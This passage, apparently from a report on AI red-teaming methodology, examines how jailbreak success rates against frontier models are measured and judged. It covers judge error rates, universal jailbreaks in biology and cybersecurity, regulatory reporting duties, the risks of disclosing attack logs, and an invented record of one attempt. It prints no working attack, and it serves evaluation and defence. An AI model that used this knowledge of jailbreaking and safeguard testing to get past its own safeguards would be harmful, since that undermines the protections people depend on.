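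Unusually, the report gives error rates for its judge, which combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini. In a sample of 600 replies labelled by people, the judge counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At these error rates, by the judge-error formula given earlier, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of goals for its expected measured success rate to reach 75%. In biology, the judge missed about a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average.

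Finding no universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11%. However, the misses can't be spread evenly over all attacks, because ten of the expert's attacks passed the 75% threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The error rates are also uncertain, because most of the sample was balanced by the judge's own verdicts and people rechecked only the labels that disagreed with the judge. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change the comparison between models, which is plausible for a difference as large as 385 to zero.

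The full report lists differences in test conditions that the launch statement describes as identical. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three models in the week of 13 July. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol started at medium reasoning effort, while Grok and Gemini ran at high. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make a model harder to break, so the lower setting probably put the two best-performing models at a disadvantage. The maximum reply length ranged from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens, but fewer than 0.1% of replies at the lowest limit may have been cut off.

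The list of models gives product names without dated snapshots. For Fable 5, the test week is more informative than the product name, because it shows that the test ran after July's new classifier and before August's looser biology filter. A repeat of the test in September could therefore find a universal biology jailbreak without contradicting the July result.

#### The Artificial Analysis index

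Artificial Analysis's index combines four public tests with one of its own, which applies common attack techniques. The index includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the highest score. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

Two models with the same score can therefore have very different failure rates. Suppose refusals counted twice as much as answers in a weighted average. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 85% of harmful requests and answered every harmless one would also score 90, although it would fail on three times as many harmful requests. The index can help a company choose a model for its staff, but readers cannot work out an attack success rate from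 the score alone.

#### Why the figures cannot be combined

These scales cannot be converted into one another. If each of 1,000 attacks succeeds on 5.7% of a domain's goals, the average success rate is 5.7% and none of the attacks is universal. The average would be the same if 76 of the attacks succeeded on 75% of goals and the rest always failed, but those 76 would be universal jailbreaks. A reader who knows only the average cannot tell which case applies, and so cannot use it to estimate how much a search for a universal jailbreak would cost.

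The trackers also used different goals, attacks and judges, and some of the models differ. Gray Swan's 5.7% is for Gemini 4 Neon, for example, while FAR.AI's $278 is for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model does well on one tracker and badly on another, both results may be correct.

### What official documents ask for

European law sets the most demanding requirements. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) explains in more detail how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed.

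The code's safety and security chapter calls for evaluations that other people could reproduce. Its examples of good practice include large enough samples and checks of statistical significance and power. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a model report that explains how they ran and scored each evaluation and how the results compare across model versions. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

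Five samples can reveal a broken harness or a judge that misreads refusals, but they will usually miss rare failures. If 2% of replies are harmful, five random samples contain no harmful reply about 90% of the time. The AI Office can request more samples. The code sets no minimum number of attempts and no rule for counting them.

It is more specific about updates, requiring a developer to revise the model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has materially weakened. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, the developer must finish the revision before releasing the change. Each revision needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed. For a developer's most capable models, a new report is due at least every six months, with some exceptions.

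Developers therefore don't have to submit a new report for every new snapshot or filter. A change like the loosening of Fable 5's biology filter would require one only if it materially weakened the developer's safety case, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. The public may also see much less than the AI Office does, because the code calls for a published summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and developers can remove sensitive details from it.

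American guidance is voluntary and focuses more on measurement. CAISI's draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (January 2026), covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share details of their methods and claim only what the test supports. It covers benchmarks in general and does not set a number of attempts for red-teaming.

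NIST's February 2026 report on evaluation statistics explains how to use mixed models, which are statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. In red-teaming, the same approach could separate differences between goals from chance differences between repeated attempts. It relies on more assumptions than a simple average, so a tester should check that the statistical model fits the data.

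The UK AI Security Institute publishes methods and tools instead of binding rules. It has released the Inspect software and HiBayES, a framework for analysing test results that are grouped by task or model. To assess safeguards, it also measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second.

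The time to a first success is a useful measure of effort, but it is as noisy as a count of attempts. If each figure comes from one search and the chance of success per minute is constant, the times for two equally secure models would differ by a factor of at least 42 about 5% of the time. Experts also learn as they work, so the result depends on who attacked the model and what they already knew. Anyone repeating the test would need to know the number of searches and the team's experience, as well as the hours.

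### What full disclosure would cost

The best argument for publishing complete logs is that other people can find errors the original testers missed. With the stored replies, they can apply a new judge, recalculate an any-of-k rate or separate results from two snapshots, none of which is possible with only an average. With old checkpoints, they can also run the side-by-side tests described earlier.

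Storing the conversation logs is cheap. The first stage of FAR.AI's test needed 1,500 attacks on each of 40 goals, or 60,000 conversations per model, which would take up 1.2 gigabytes at 20 kilobytes each. Labour costs more, because someone has to check the logs, remove private information and control access. Keeping an old model available for testing costs even more, since it occupies hardware and may need old serving software and filters. A developer could reduce this cost by storing the weights and running them only for approved studies.

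Security is a stronger objection, because a complete log of successful attacks contains working jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced. It may also reveal system prompts, filter settings or customers' data. Even a log from an old checkpoint can be dangerous if the checkpoint's weaknesses remain unfixed or the newer model shares them.

As a compromise, FAR.AI published a redacted report. It sent the full version to the developers before publication and offers it on request to governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. But this also prevents outsiders from checking whether every prompt is really harmful, which was a serious problem in the list of 160 prompts discussed near the start.

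Publishing an attack can also make it harder to replicate. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. Private reporting gives the developer time to preserve the evidence and fix the problem, but it requires a channel that researchers trust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers currently have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

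Nobody can check a jailbreak claim if all the evidence is kept secret. The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined examples from a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. A record of which model answered and the provider's request ID could help settle such a dispute without publishing the harmful text.

A tester can also publish a hash of each prompt and reply and give the originals to a trusted reviewer, who can then confirm that nobody changed the text later. Outsiders could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the published hash, so the tester should add a secret random string to each text before hashing it and share that string only with the reviewer.

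### An example record for one attempt

The record below describes an invented attempt against a hosted model. The tester requested one model, but a fallback model produced the successful reply.

| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Run 31, goal 18, attempt 7 of 20 |
| Plan | 20 attempts for every goal, no early stopping; report mean and any-of-20 rates |
| Goal list | Fraud list, version 1.2, with file hash |
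| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Attack | Method name, code version and hash of the full prompt |
| Conversation | New, with no earlier messages |
| System prompt and tools | Hash of the full text; no tools |
| Service | Provider's own API, with API version and region |
| Model requested | model-a-2026-10-05 |
| Model that answered | model-b-2026-05-28 |
| Fallback setting | On, with model-b-2026-05-28 named in the request |
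| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, no seed available |
| Reasoning and length | High effort; limit of 8,192 tokens |
| Safeguards | Provider's default filters; model A blocked, category "fraud" |
| Reply | Hash of the full text; ended normally after 912 tokens |
| Provider's identifiers | Request ID and system fingerprint |
| Errors and cache | No errors or harness retries; cache off |
| Judge | judge-c-2026-09-01, instructions version 4, temperature 0 |
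| Verdict | Score 0.86, cut-off 0.75, success |
| Human check | Success, confirmed by one reviewer who did not see the score |
| Full text | Restricted archive; available to approved reviewers |

For an open-weight model on the tester's own machine, the record should also include the hashes, number format and serving details from the earlier table of layers, plus the hardware, batch size and seed. Settings that stay the same throughout a run can go in one shared file, but the model that answered, the safeguard response and any errors belong with each attempt because they can change between requests.
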